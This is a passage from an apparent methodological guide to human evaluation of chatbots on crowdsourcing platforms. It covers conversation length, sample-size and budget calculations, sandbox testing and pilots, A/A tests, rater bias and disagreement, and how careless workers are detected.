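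The threat of rejection may also influence workers' answers, since those who fear losing pay over an unusual opinion have a reason to give the answer they think the requester wants. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22% of workers said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being done too quickly, and 42% said that when a task has a minimum time, they do other things until it has passed.

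Researchers can avoid much of this harm by deciding separately whether to pay for work and whether to use it. *POQue* removed the work of 26 people but still paid the 16 who had apparently tried to follow the instructions. In its Prolific surveys, *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) withheld payment only from people who failed a comprehension check at the start or two attention checks in the same survey. It asked these people to return the survey instead of formally rejecting their submissions.

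### How long should a conversation be?

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, the worker and the model took six turns each, while Ji and colleagues required at least ten messages from the worker. Rare faults are more likely to appear in longer conversations. If a model writes something absurd in 2% of its replies, a worker has an 11% chance of seeing at least one absurd reply in six, 18% in ten and 45% in thirty.

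Contradictions increase even faster with length, because each reply can contradict any earlier one. Six replies make 15 pairs and ten make 45, so the longer conversation gives a model three times as many opportunities to contradict itself. Workers also cannot tell from a short chat whether the model's jokes become tiresome after a week.

A longer conversation produces only one final rating, so doubling the length roughly halves the number of ratings a laboratory can buy. Six turns may be enough if a model's faults appear in most conversations. If the new model is supposed to have a better memory, the study needs conversations long enough to test that memory, even if that means having fewer of them.

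### How much work should one HIT contain?

When a HIT includes several conversations, the worker reads the instructions only once and can compare models. Ji and colleagues also used six conversations per HIT so that they could adjust for some workers scoring higher than others. They subtracted each worker's average score and divided by the standard deviation of that worker's scores, estimating both from 42 scores (seven ratings for each of the six conversations).

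However, a 40-minute HIT can tire people, and someone who stops after five conversations gets nothing. In the GuessWhich study, almost a quarter of those who started the ten-game HIT did not finish, even with a $5 reward. Ji and colleagues shuffled the models so that none always came last, but judgements from tired workers still add noise. Unless the study needs many ratings from each person, one or two conversations per HIT are kinder to workers. A worker who wants to continue can take another HIT, up to a limit.

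### Limits on each worker's contribution

Without a limit on how many tasks each worker can do, a few people can dominate the results. The median worker in the data from Hara and colleagues did about 130 HITs, while the busiest did 107,432. If one worker makes 300 of the 1,000 judgements in a study, the win rate partly reflects that person's taste.

Setting Mephisto's maximum number of units per worker to one ensures that every conversation comes from a different person. The limit should cover the whole study, including later batches, or a worker could reach it again in each batch.

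A low limit also means that more people have to read the instructions and do the training. As the $0.02 example shows, this can reduce the hourly wage considerably. Paying for training separately keeps the wage fair even for someone who then does only one task.

### How many comparisons are enough?

A study needs enough comparisons to distinguish a real preference from chance. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equally good models, and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of a chosen size. This second figure is the study's power. If workers truly prefer one model in a share p of comparisons, the number needed is approximately

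n = (0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The constant 0.98 comes from the 5% risk, counting errors in either direction, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Small leads are common even between very different models, such as BlenderBot 3B and its much smaller version (49% to 66%). Researchers should choose the smallest lead that would affect their decision and plan enough comparisons to detect it. The formula assumes that every comparison has a winner. If 10% are ties and the researchers leave them out, they need 216 comparisons to get 194 with a winner.

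Collecting one judgement on each of many pairs is usually better than collecting several on each of a few. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing samples from the ten judgements they had for each pair. When one model was much better, identifying it took an average of 11 judgements with one worker per pair and 70 with a majority vote of seven. When the models were closer in quality, it took 187 or 273 judgements with one worker, depending on the run, and about 500 with seven.

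These numbers are somewhat optimistic because the researchers checked the result after each new pair and stopped once the lead was large enough. Each check adds another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. Researchers who use the formula above should fix the number of comparisons in advance and test the result once.

### When judgements are not independent

The formula treats every comparison as new evidence. But a worker who dislikes long replies will probably vote against the wordier model every time, so that worker's tenth vote adds less information than a first vote from someone else. If each worker makes m judgements, the required number has to be multiplied by

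1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ measures how similar one worker's judgements are to each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgements from different workers, and 1 if each worker always votes for the same model. The table uses 0.1 as an example because the real value depends on the task.

| Judgements per worker | Total needed for a 60% win rate | Total needed for a 55% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 783 |
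| 5 | 272 | 1,097 |
| 20 | 563 | 2,271 |

If each worker gives twenty judgements, a laboratory needs only 29 workers for the 60% case instead of 194, but the total number of judgements nearly triples. This can still be cheaper if training is long and each judgement is quick.

Reusing conversations has a similar effect. With 400 pairs made from 20 conversations per model, and a ρ of 0.05 for each model's conversations, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 2.9. The 400 comparisons give about as much information as 138 independent ones, even if each comes from a different worker. More votes on the same conversations help less and less, so the laboratory should collect new conversations instead.

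### A budget for comparing two models

Suppose a laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. Each worker talks to both models in random order, writes ten messages to each, rates both conversations, and picks the better model or declares a tie. Nobody takes part twice and every conversation is new, so the comparisons are close to independent.

Allowing for 10% ties, the laboratory needs 216 usable comparisons. In three runs by Ji and colleagues, between 56% and 70% of workers passed the quality checks, or about 65% overall. At that rate, the laboratory would need to recruit 333 workers (216 / 0.65).

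Each worker needs about three minutes for the consent form and instructions, seven for each conversation and its ratings, and one for the final choice. A task with two conversations therefore takes about 18 minutes, which costs $4.50 at $15 an hour. The table uses Mechanical Turk's fee; a laboratory using another platform would substitute that platform's fee.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
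| Pilot | 20 workers × $4.50 | $90.00 |
| Main study | 333 workers × $4.50 | $1,498.50 |
| Part payment for people who stop halfway | 40 workers × $2.25 | $90.00 |
| Bonuses for crashes and slow replies | 5% of the main study | $75.00 |
| Total for workers | | $1,753.50 |
| Platform fee | 20% | $350.70 |
| Total | | $2,104.20 |

This comes to almost $11 for each of the 194 usable comparisons. The laboratory pays workers even when it discards their data, so excluding more of them does not save money. Posting the main study as a single HIT with 333 assignments would have added $299.70 in fees.

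The largest uncertainty is how much the models differ in quality. If the true win rate is only 55%, the laboratory needs 1,339 workers, and the main study alone costs about $7,200 with the fee. If the laboratory can afford only the smaller study, it will probably miss a lead of that size, and it should not treat a nonsignificant result as proof that the models are equally good.

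## What can be tested in the sandbox, and what needs a paid pilot?

The study budgeted above pays 333 workers, and one fault in the software could make all their conversations useless. Researchers can look for such faults for free in the sandbox, a test copy of the Mechanical Turk marketplace. They can then run a pilot, a small paid run with real workers, to find problems that appear only when strangers take part.

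### How the sandbox worked

The sandbox had one website for requesters and another for workers. Amazon's *Setting Up Accounts and Tools* told researchers to open an account on each, so that they could post a HIT as the requester and then complete it as a worker. Amazon charged no fees and paid no rewards there, and the requester's balance was always $10,000 in pretend money.

According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk Developer Sandbox*, a requester only had to change a web address to move a program from the sandbox to the real marketplace. This made it easy to post an unfinished task to real workers by mistake. ParlAI's crowdsourcing tools used the sandbox by default, so a researcher who forgot the setting ran a free test rather than a paid task.

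Changing the address was not always enough, because qualifications had different IDs in the sandbox and on the live site. Eargle (2021), in *How to add Premium Qualifications?*, explains that even a requester's own qualification existed in only one of them, and that a HIT would not post if it used an ID from the other. Some software avoided this problem by skipping the check. The oTree guide *MTurk & Prolific* notes that this toolkit for online experiments ignores qualification requirements in sandbox mode, so a test could succeed even if the real HIT would exclude every worker the researcher wanted.

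Mephisto also lets researchers test without a marketplace. Urbanek and Ringshia describe a mock provider that replaces the marketplace, and a setting that runs the server on the researcher's own computer.

### Playing the worker

Suppose a researcher is testing the six-turn chat about a hobby. She posts a few conversations, signs in as a worker and accepts one. The page looks fine on her large monitor, but on a laptop the send button is below the edge of the screen. Amazon advised requesters to try every HIT in all the major browsers to catch problems like this.

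She fixes the page and starts again. After her sixth message the model replies, but the page waits for a seventh. Her code never checks for `episode_done`, so the conversation cannot end and a worker could not submit it. She also reloads the page halfway through a conversation and leaves another idle until it times out, because real workers will do both.

Next, she compares the saved record with what she entered. She typed an emoji and quotation marks because careless code can garble them, and chose "badly" as her rating. If the rating is missing or different, the program is not saving answers correctly. The record should also include the model's name and the time of every message, since she cannot reconstruct them later.

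She opens a second conversation while the first is still running, because testing one at a time would not reveal a memory problem. If memory use rises by about the size of the model, the program is loading a new copy for every worker.

Finally, she tries to accept the HIT from an account without the required qualification, and she fails the onboarding test on purpose to see whether the soft block works. If her software ignores qualifications in the sandbox, she has to check the settings against the real IDs by hand and then watch the first few paid workers closely.

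### What a researcher cannot find out alone

The researcher is a poor judge of her own instructions, and works faster than a stranger because she already knows what to do. She is also unlikely to find the shortcuts that a hurried worker would, such as pasting the same sentence six times.

In *The Moment Before You Hit Launch*, Moss suggests asking friends and colleagues to try the study. They may catch confusing wording, but they are more patient than people who do crowd work for a living, and they can ask the researcher what she meant.

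Testing with two browser tabs also reveals little about how the system handles many workers at once. On Connect, a panel run by CloudResearch, the platform notifies suitable participants as soon as a study opens, so many may arrive within minutes. Researchers can simulate this for free with a script that acts as 50 workers at once. This will show whether replies slow down and whether the cap on simultaneous conversations works, but not how the system handles people who leave partway through or reload the page.

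### How large should a pilot be?

The non-profit Partnership on AI (2022) recommends a pilot before every new or substantially changed project. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 171 articles that mention a pilot. In 59% of them, the researchers used the pilot to help design the task, and in 20% they used it to set the price. Only 8% mentioned studying how workers behaved, which is hard to learn without a pilot.

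About 60% of the articles did not report the number of workers, the number of tasks or the pay. Where Oppenlaender and colleagues could find an exact number of workers, the average was 112 with a standard deviation of 170, so a few very large pilots probably pulled up the average. Panels recommend far fewer people. Prolific suggests around five to ten for many studies, and Moss suggests ten or twenty.

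The number of workers a pilot needs depends on how rare a problem the researcher wants to catch. If a fault affects each worker independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n pilot workers runs into it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Workers affected | 5 in the pilot | 10 in the pilot | 20 in the pilot | 50 in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
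| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 64% |

A pilot with five workers is enough to reveal instructions that confuse many people, but even a pilot with 50 could easily miss a crash that affects one worker in 50. Researchers therefore still have to watch for rare faults during the main study.

A pilot of this size cannot show which model is better. If the new model wins 12 of 20 comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Some researchers surveyed by Oppenlaender and colleagues wanted to use pilots to help calculate the size of the main study, but a win rate this uncertain is almost useless for that.

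The 11 researchers in that survey also disagreed about what makes a good pilot. Some said it should differ from the main study only in size, while others wanted room to explore. A laboratory can do both by changing things freely in an early pilot and then running the last one exactly as it plans to run the main study. Prolific suggests recruiting experienced participants for more detailed feedback, which makes sense early on, but in the last pilot they might understand instructions that would confuse a newcomer.

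### Reading the logs

It helps to look first at the workers who left. In *Best Practices for Setting up and Launching Online Studies*, Moss, Litman and Robinson say that close to zero or a few per cent of people who start a study on Connect normally return it, and that more than 20% is a sign of trouble. Live conversations probably lose more people than surveys do, as the GuessWhich study did. Knowing when workers leave is more useful than knowing how many do. If most leave during the instructions, the task may not match its description, and if they leave after the model's third reply, the researcher should read that reply.

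The times show where workers slow down and whether anyone finished too quickly to have read the conversation. *Crowdsourcing tips*, a guide on a University of Washington website, also recommends reading each worker's messages together. One "ok cool" looks normal, but six in a row from the same person suggest a shortcut. The researcher could then ask for full sentences or change the topic.

Ratings from a paid pilot can reveal a badly chosen question. If nearly everyone gives both models 5 out of 5, the ratings can't show whether one is better. A pilot may also expose bad control items, which are questions with known answers. In one study that Oppenlaender and colleagues reviewed, the researchers found that their known answers were too strict. When several otherwise careful workers fail the same item, the expected answer is probably wrong.

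Workers can explain some problems if the page has a comment box. Mephisto has a component for this, and Urbanek and Ringshia suggest paying a bonus for useful feedback.

### Paying pilot workers and using their data

Pilot workers often earn too little because the researcher is still guessing how long the task takes. Oppenlaender and colleagues admit they underestimated this themselves, and found that few articles mentioned making up the difference. If the task in the budget takes 24 minutes instead of 18, the reward should have been $6.00 instead of $4.50. Paying each of 20 pilot workers a $1.50 bonus would correct this for $36, including the 20% fee. The same mistake in the main study would underpay 333 people by about $500 in total.

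Prolific lets researchers either add more places to the pilot or copy the study and exclude the pilot's participants. Copying the study is safer if anything changed after the pilot, because the pilot conversations then come from a different task. If nothing changed, researchers can keep the pilot data, provided they decided to do so before seeing which model was ahead.

### A/A tests

In an A/A test, the same model appears on both sides of a comparison, so each side should win about half the time. Li and colleagues ran three such tests of ACUTE-EVAL, using their best questions about how engaging, interesting and human a speaker was. All three results were close to 50–50.

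Suppose a test compares two copies of the same model, and workers choose the conversation on the left in 68 of 100 pairs. If position had no effect, the count would fall outside the range from 40 to 60 in fewer than 4% of tests. Workers may have a habit of clicking on the left, or the page may make the left conversation easier to read. If the program shuffles the sides, either bias helps both copies equally and each still wins about half the pairs, so the researcher has to count wins by position to notice the problem.

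Counting wins by copy is therefore useful too. If the second copy wins 68 times wherever it appears, the procedure is probably treating the two copies differently. Perhaps one copy's conversations come from another day, or the program sometimes records a win under the wrong name. In a live test, one copy may be running on a slower computer. With only a few conversations per copy, one copy may also have better ones by luck, so the test needs many.

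Workers who click at random will also split 50–50 on an A/A test, so passing one doesn't show that workers can detect a difference between models. To show that, researchers need a second test with an obvious answer, such as a person against a model that repeats itself. An A/A test also can't reveal a preference for long replies, because both copies of the model write replies of about the same length.

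Small biases are also hard to detect. If workers choose the left side 60% of the time, a test with 100 judgements will miss the bias slightly more than half the time. But running three tests at the usual 5% threshold gives a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so a surprising result is a reason to inspect the page and repeat the test before changing anything.

### Releasing the study in batches

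After the pilot, a laboratory can release the main study in stages, perhaps 30 conversations, then 100, then the rest, so that a fault caught in the first batch spoils only 30 conversations. Every batch should include the same number of conversations with each model, because scores can change from day to day.

Notes from a 2019 workshop by the Community Data Science Collective, a research group, warn that on Mechanical Turk the same person could work on every new batch. oTree's guide recommends a custom qualification to keep earlier participants out.

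The laboratory should decide in advance what will make it pause the study. It might pause if any conversation is missing from the saved data, if a much larger share of workers leave than in the pilot, or if the typical hourly wage falls below the promised rate. These rules do not depend on which model is scoring higher, so the laboratory can check them as often as it likes.

Stopping early because one model has pulled ahead can raise the risk of declaring a false winner. If the laboratory tests two equally good models after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, that risk is about 14% instead of 5%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, it needs a p-value below about 0.016 at each check. It has to choose the number of checks and the threshold before the first batch.

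### When the program crashes

A crash can leave orphan HITs, which workers can still accept even though no program is running to respond. Urbanek and colleagues recommend a clean-up script that finds the crashed task and removes these HITs. The clean-up should come first, since more workers may lose time while the HITs stay open. The researcher can then recover whatever Mephisto saved before the crash, fix the fault, test the fix in the sandbox and restart with a small batch.

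The laboratory should be able to identify from its log who was connected and pay everyone affected without waiting for complaints. It can add a bonus to another task the worker completed, but if the worker's first task crashed, it could instead post a one-click HIT requiring a qualification that only that worker has. Paying the full reward is simplest, because the worker was not at fault.

Crashes can also bias the results. If the server runs out of memory during long conversations, the remaining data will contain too many short ones. Researchers should count the conversations lost for each model and replace them in a new batch that includes every model.

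### Test modes on other panels

Prolific offers a preview of what participants will see and a fuller test mode, still in limited beta. According to Prolific's *Test study as a participant*, the researcher creates a test participant account, takes the study with it and approves the submission. This also tests the completion code and the payment. Unlike the sandbox, the test mode requires real money in the researcher's account, which Prolific refunds within 24 hours of the study's completion or closure.

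Each researcher can create only one test account through the website, but Prolific's *Testing study set up* also describes how to create them with a program. Colleagues in the same workspace can join with their own test accounts, so two researchers could test a two-person chat.

Researchers can create a project on Connect without publishing it and preview a few items, according to CloudResearch. At launch, they choose between a pilot and the full study. Connect automatically pauses a study if more than half of the people who start it return it, or if several report technical problems in the first few minutes. A pause keeps new participants out but lets current ones finish. If the researcher then copies the project to correct its settings, Connect excludes everyone who took part in the original.

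Researchers can also adapt studies they built for Mechanical Turk. The documentation for Potato, a tool for collecting people's judgements, says that an archived study still opens and keeps its attention checks, but needs new login settings for a panel such as Prolific or Connect. It also needs a new pilot, because the old one measured how long the task took a different group of workers.

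## Why do careful workers give inconsistent judgements?

Even after a successful pilot, careful workers will disagree with each other in the main study. They may use the scale differently, see different parts of a conversation or like different things. Researchers need to know the cause to decide whether to remove the disagreement or report it.

### Harsh and lenient workers

*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov and Miller, 2018) includes a conversation in which a model answered a remark about hiking by writing "I love hiking" three times in one message. The worker gave the conversation 3 out of 4, but another careful worker could easily have given it 1.

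Differences in how harshly workers rate cancel out if every worker rates every model equally often, but they can skew the comparison when harsh and lenient workers rate different mixes of models. In the invented example below, two workers have three conversations each and rate them from 0 to 100.

| | Ratings of model A | Ratings of model B | Worker's mean | Worker's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
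| Harsh worker | 30, 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Lenient worker | 95 | 85, 90 | 90 | 5 |
| Average of all ratings | 55 | 65 | | |

Both workers prefer model A. Model B still has the higher average, because the lenient worker rated it twice and the harsh worker only once.

Standardising the scores corrects this:

standardised score = (rating − worker's mean) / worker's standard deviation

The harsh worker's ratings become 0 and 1 for model A and −1 for model B, and the lenient worker's become 1 for model A and −1 and 0 for model B. Model A now averages 0.67 and model B −0.67. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because the lenient worker uses a smaller part of the scale, so a five-point difference in that worker's ratings means as much as a ten-point difference in the harsh worker's.

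Ji and colleagues standardised their scores in this way after reversing the ratings for "robotic" and "repetitive", where a high number is bad. They also labelled only the two ends of the scale, because they expected words such as "good" and "excellent" to make workers less consistent.

Standardising works poorly when each worker gives only a few ratings. If a worker gives only two ratings and they differ, they always become −0.71 and 0.71, whether they were 50 and 51 or 0 and 100. If all of a worker's ratings are the same, the standard deviation is zero and the standardised scores are undefined.

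Standardising scores can also mislead when workers see different models. A worker who talks only to model A will give it an average standardised score of exactly zero, however much they like it. A worker who gets only the two best models will push one of them below zero. Assigning models at random keeps this from favouring any one model, but standardising still makes the differences between models look smaller than they are. The best solution is to have every worker rate the same models. Ji and colleagues had ten models, too many for one HIT, so each worker talked to five of them and to one deliberately bad model, which at least gave all workers one low point in common.

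Kulikov and Miller used a Bayesian correction instead. They treated each rating as the sum of the model's quality, the worker's bias and a random error, and estimated the qualities and biases together. The method assumes that a worker's bias is probably small, but gives this assumption less weight as ratings accumulate. If the models' true qualities were known, a worker who gave one rating a point too low would be estimated to be half a point too harsh. After five such ratings, the estimate would be 0.83 points.

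This method works better with few ratings and accounts for which models each worker saw. However, it corrects only for workers who are harsh or lenient overall, not for those who use a narrow part of the scale.

Kulikov and Miller used 41 workers and 201 conversations to compare three ways for the same model to choose its words. After the correction, one of the two best methods rose from 2.67 to 2.70 out of 4, and the other fell from 2.80 to 2.67. Each corrected score had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, much larger than the gap between them. Neither method was therefore a clear winner, and the raw lead was not good evidence of a difference.

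### Anchoring and order

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested this with 77 Mechanical Turk workers who had the Masters qualification. The workers read 50 sets of replies from three models and scored them for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw a standard reply with a score of 100 for both qualities.

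The table shows the average scores and how well workers agreed, measured by the intraclass correlation. This is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies, and close to 0 when most of it comes from workers or chance.

| | Average score | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen, no anchor | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
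| Both questions on one screen, anchor | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One question per screen, no anchor | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One question per screen, anchor | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The anchor raised the average by 14 points when both questions were on one screen and by 8 when they were on separate screens. It also raised agreement in three of the four comparisons. Santhanam and colleagues note that anchoring may have caused this extra agreement, since workers who all stay close to 100 will agree whether or not they judge well. Workers who took less time than average also tended to agree more than slower ones, another sign that agreement does not prove that workers were careful.

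A more favourable explanation is that the standard reply gives workers a common unit. Without one, when workers can use any number, one person's 50 may be another's 500. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because workers saw the number and the reply together. Each group also had only 18 to 22 workers, so the very low agreement of 0.15 may be partly due to chance.

Researchers who need a reference reply should show the same one for every model and should not compare the scores with those from a study that used a different reference. Putting each question on its own screen may weaken the anchoring effect, but it is not clearly better overall, because workers in one of the groups that saw the questions this way agreed poorly on coherence.

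Earlier conversations can also anchor a worker's judgement of later ones. A mediocre model may seem better after a terrible model than after an excellent one. Shuffling the models spreads this effect among them but doesn't remove it. To check for it, researchers can rank the models using only each worker's first conversation, since no earlier conversation could have influenced it. If this ranking differs from the full ranking by more than the smaller sample would explain, order probably matters.

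Question order can also affect consistency. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) had Mechanical Turk workers rate replies to Twitter conversations. Agreement rose slightly when workers gave their overall score on a separate page before answering more detailed questions.

### How much of the conversation workers see

A worker who reads only the last two messages of the conversation about tomatoes can't tell that the model's question doesn't take into account the balcony mentioned earlier, and may rate the question too highly.

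Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, measured this effect using replies from 40 conversations about films in which one person asked for a recommendation and another played the system. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each reply was relevant, and three judged how useful it was on a three-point scale. Different groups saw none, some or all of the earlier messages. The workers who judged usefulness also saw the user's next message, which often contained a reaction to the recommendation.

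Siro and colleagues then tried replacing the earlier messages with the user's first request or with a summary by GPT-4. The table shows the workers' agreement, measured with kappa.

| What workers saw before the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some of the earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
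| Only a summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Workers who saw no earlier messages rated more replies as relevant. Siro and colleagues suggest that people assume a reply is relevant when they have no evidence against it.

Workers agreed less about usefulness when they saw the whole conversation. Sometimes the system recommended a film that had already come up, and the user then said they would watch it. Some workers may have rated the reply lower for the repetition, while others may have gone by the user's reaction. The extra messages contained conflicting evidence, and workers had no instructions on how to weigh it.

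High agreement could also be misleading. Workers who saw no earlier messages agreed fairly well with each other about usefulness, but only 15% of their labels matched those from workers who saw all the earlier messages. Random choices among three labels would match about 33% of the time, so the two groups were consistently reaching different answers. Agreement within either group could not show which was right.

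Showing workers the user's first request is a promising remedy, since it gave the highest agreement for both qualities without making them read the whole conversation. But users in these conversations usually wanted the same kind of film throughout, so their first request was a good guide to what they wanted later. It would be less useful in a chat that moves from tomatoes to holidays, and it would not help workers spot a contradiction or a forgotten detail. For short chats, it is safer to show everything. The study also had no ratings from the original users, so it could measure how well workers agreed under each method but not how accurate their answers were.

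### Vague questions

Workers may interpret the same question differently. In their preliminary trials, Lowe and colleagues asked 18 workers how specific each reply was to its context, and how much background information a reader needed to understand the conversation. Agreement between workers, measured by kappa, was only 0.12 for specificity and 0.05 for background. They suspected that the terms were hard to understand, so in a second trial they asked how common the reply was instead of how specific, and kappa rose to 0.31.

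The new question was clearer but had a different meaning. "My uncle breeds llamas" is an uncommon reply, but it isn't specific to a conversation about tomatoes. Researchers who reword a question to improve agreement should check that it still measures what they want to know.

Agreement on overall quality was much higher, at 0.63. This figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the main study, in which Lowe and colleagues had removed workers whose agreement was below 0.2. Scores for staying on topic correlated at 0.72 with the overall scores, so the extra question added little information. Lowe and colleagues eventually asked only for overall quality.

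*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) found that other qualities do need separate questions. More than 100 workers talked to each of 28 versions of a chat model for six turns and then answered eight questions, including how much they had enjoyed talking to their partner (engagingness), how interesting the conversation was, and whether they thought the partner was a person or a program (humanness). Other workers talked to a person and answered the same questions. The table shows scores out of 4, after the same kind of correction for harsh and lenient workers that Kulikov and Miller used.

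| Partner | Engaging | Interesting | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Model that avoids repetition | 2.82 | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Model that avoids repetition and asks more questions | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.35 |
| Person | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.35 |

Reducing repetition improved all three scores. The version that also asked more questions was almost as engaging as a person, but it scored a full point lower for humanness. These ratings are consistent because a worker can enjoy a chat and still recognize that the partner is a program. Averaging the three answers into one quality score would hide the difference.

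The scores for engagingness and interestingness are nearly the same in every row, so workers may have answered both questions from one general impression. Another problem may be the wording of the question. See and colleagues asked how interesting the conversation was, and they suggest that workers may have rated the task of getting to know a stranger rather than the model.

Three versions of a dialog model that used rarer words had scored between 2.81 and 2.94 for interestingness, compared with 2.84 for the version that only avoided repetition. When workers read conversations side by side and chose the more interesting speaker, the same three versions won 56%, 76% and 84% of their comparisons against that version.

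Asking about the speaker may have helped, but See and colleagues had also replaced ratings with comparisons, so it is unclear which change mattered. "More information" was the most common reason for choosing each of the three versions, and extra detail, like length, is easier to notice in a side-by-side comparison. Still, a question about the model should name the model, not the conversation, and the wording is easy to fix.

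Workers may also notice a problem without identifying its cause. One version asked a question in nearly every reply. Workers enjoyed it less than the version in the third row of the table, but only 12% said it asked about them too much. An overall rating can therefore reveal a problem that workers don't report when asked about it directly.

### The worker's half of the conversation

In a live evaluation, each worker judges a different conversation, so two workers can rate the same model differently and both be accurate. For example, one worker might talk with the model about tomatoes and say it followed the conversation "partly". Another might write only short remarks about the weather, which give the model nothing to remember, and say it followed the conversation "well".

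Ji and colleagues let workers choose their own topics, and about 84% of those who passed the quality checks picked something they liked. When two workers who passed the checks had talked to the same models, their ratings most often correlated at between 0.6 and 0.7. The two had chosen the same topic in only 5% of the conversations, so some of the disagreement probably came from real differences in how the models performed on different topics.

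Giving everyone the same topic would reduce this variation, but the study would then show only how well the models discuss that topic. A shared topic may be unnecessary if there are enough conversations. In another run, Ji and colleagues gave workers an opening topic from the model's persona, and the models' average scores correlated at 0.984 with those from freely chosen topics. However, the ten models differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely. Topics could still change the ranking of two similar models.

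Researchers can find out how much the conversations matter by having several other workers read and rate each one. If the readers agree about each conversation but their ratings vary widely between conversations with the same model, the model's performance varies. The study then needs more conversations, not more judges for each one. If readers disagree about the same conversation, the cause is more likely to be the question, the scale or the readers' tastes.

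### Telling error from taste

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates several causes of disagreement. An item may be so ambiguous that even careful people misjudge it. A worker may have a lasting trait that affects their judgements, such as harshness or unfamiliarity with the subject. The same worker may also slip when tired or distracted. The resulting differences are errors if there is one correct answer, but the paper also allows for tasks in which the true answer differs from person to person.

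Asking workers to judge the same item again helps identify slips, because a slip is unlikely to happen twice in the same way. It also shows how much agreement to expect between workers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated even their clearer choices only about 74% of the time. If slips are independent, two people with identical tastes and the same rate of slips would agree about as often. Only agreement well below that level is reason to suspect that their tastes differ. People may remember their first answers, though, which would make the expected level too high.

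Consistent differences between workers can come from misunderstanding as well as taste. Someone who thinks "coherent" means "grammatical" will make the same mistake every time. Asking workers for a short reason helps distinguish the two causes, since "it has no spelling mistakes" suggests a misunderstanding and "I prefer short answers" suggests a preference.

A worker's other judgements can also help identify errors. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, treats a vote as most likely to be an error when it is unusual for the person who cast it. By this reasoning, a vote doesn't need rechecking merely because it differs from the majority, but a single vote for a cold reply is worth rechecking if the worker nearly always chooses the warmer one.

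Removing every minority opinion would hide useful results. Suppose 100 workers each compare four pairs of conversations from two models, and each model wins half of the comparisons. This could happen for very different reasons:

| | Two votes by the same worker match | Votes by two different workers match |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random because the models seem equal | 50% | 50% |
| Half of the workers always prefer A and half always prefer B | 100% | about 50% |

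Careful workers may disagree because two models are equally good or because the models suit different people. The win rate and the agreement between workers are the same in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only if each worker judges several pairs. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) saw something similar to the first case in a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, where people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. They replaced the comparison with a yes-or-no question about each reply. In the second case, a developer might offer both styles.

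Real studies will usually fall somewhere in between, and collecting more ratings does not always reduce disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings.

Workers and researchers can differ in taste too. See and colleagues checked 100 examples themselves and picked a setting that made their model less likely to ignore what the user had said. Workers rated that version as a slightly worse listener. See and colleagues suspect that workers minded slightly nonsensical replies more than the researchers did, and bland, unrelated replies less. Screening workers for agreement with the researchers could have hidden this difference.

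Low agreement is a fault on some questions but not others. Workers who read the same conversation should be able to agree on whether the model asked about something the user had already mentioned, and if they can't, the instructions probably need work. They have less reason to agree on whether a reply is comforting. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of experts was unanimous on only about half of the replies. A brief reply could seem cold to someone who wanted emotional support and suitably restrained to someone who valued personal boundaries. *GrowLoop* therefore required its automatic judge to match the experts where they agreed, and accepted any answer within the range of reasonable opinions where they did not.

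## How do workers cheat, and how is bad work detected?

Even careful workers can disagree, but some judgements come from people who read nothing, and a few come from bots. These can be hard to detect because a random click can look just like a considered choice.

### What bad work looks like

The simplest way to cheat is to click at random, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. If a share c of the votes is random and careful workers prefer the new model in a share p of comparisons, its expected win rate is

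(1 − c)p + c/2

Random votes don't favor either model, but they can easily hide a real difference between the two. If one model's true win rate is 60% and 30% of votes are random, its win rate in the study drops to 57% on average. The study then needs about 400 comparisons, instead of 194, for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

Giving the same answer every time takes even less effort. A worker who rates every model 5 out of 5 narrows the gap between the models' averages. Other workers always pick the conversation on the left, which is one reason to randomize which side each model appears on.

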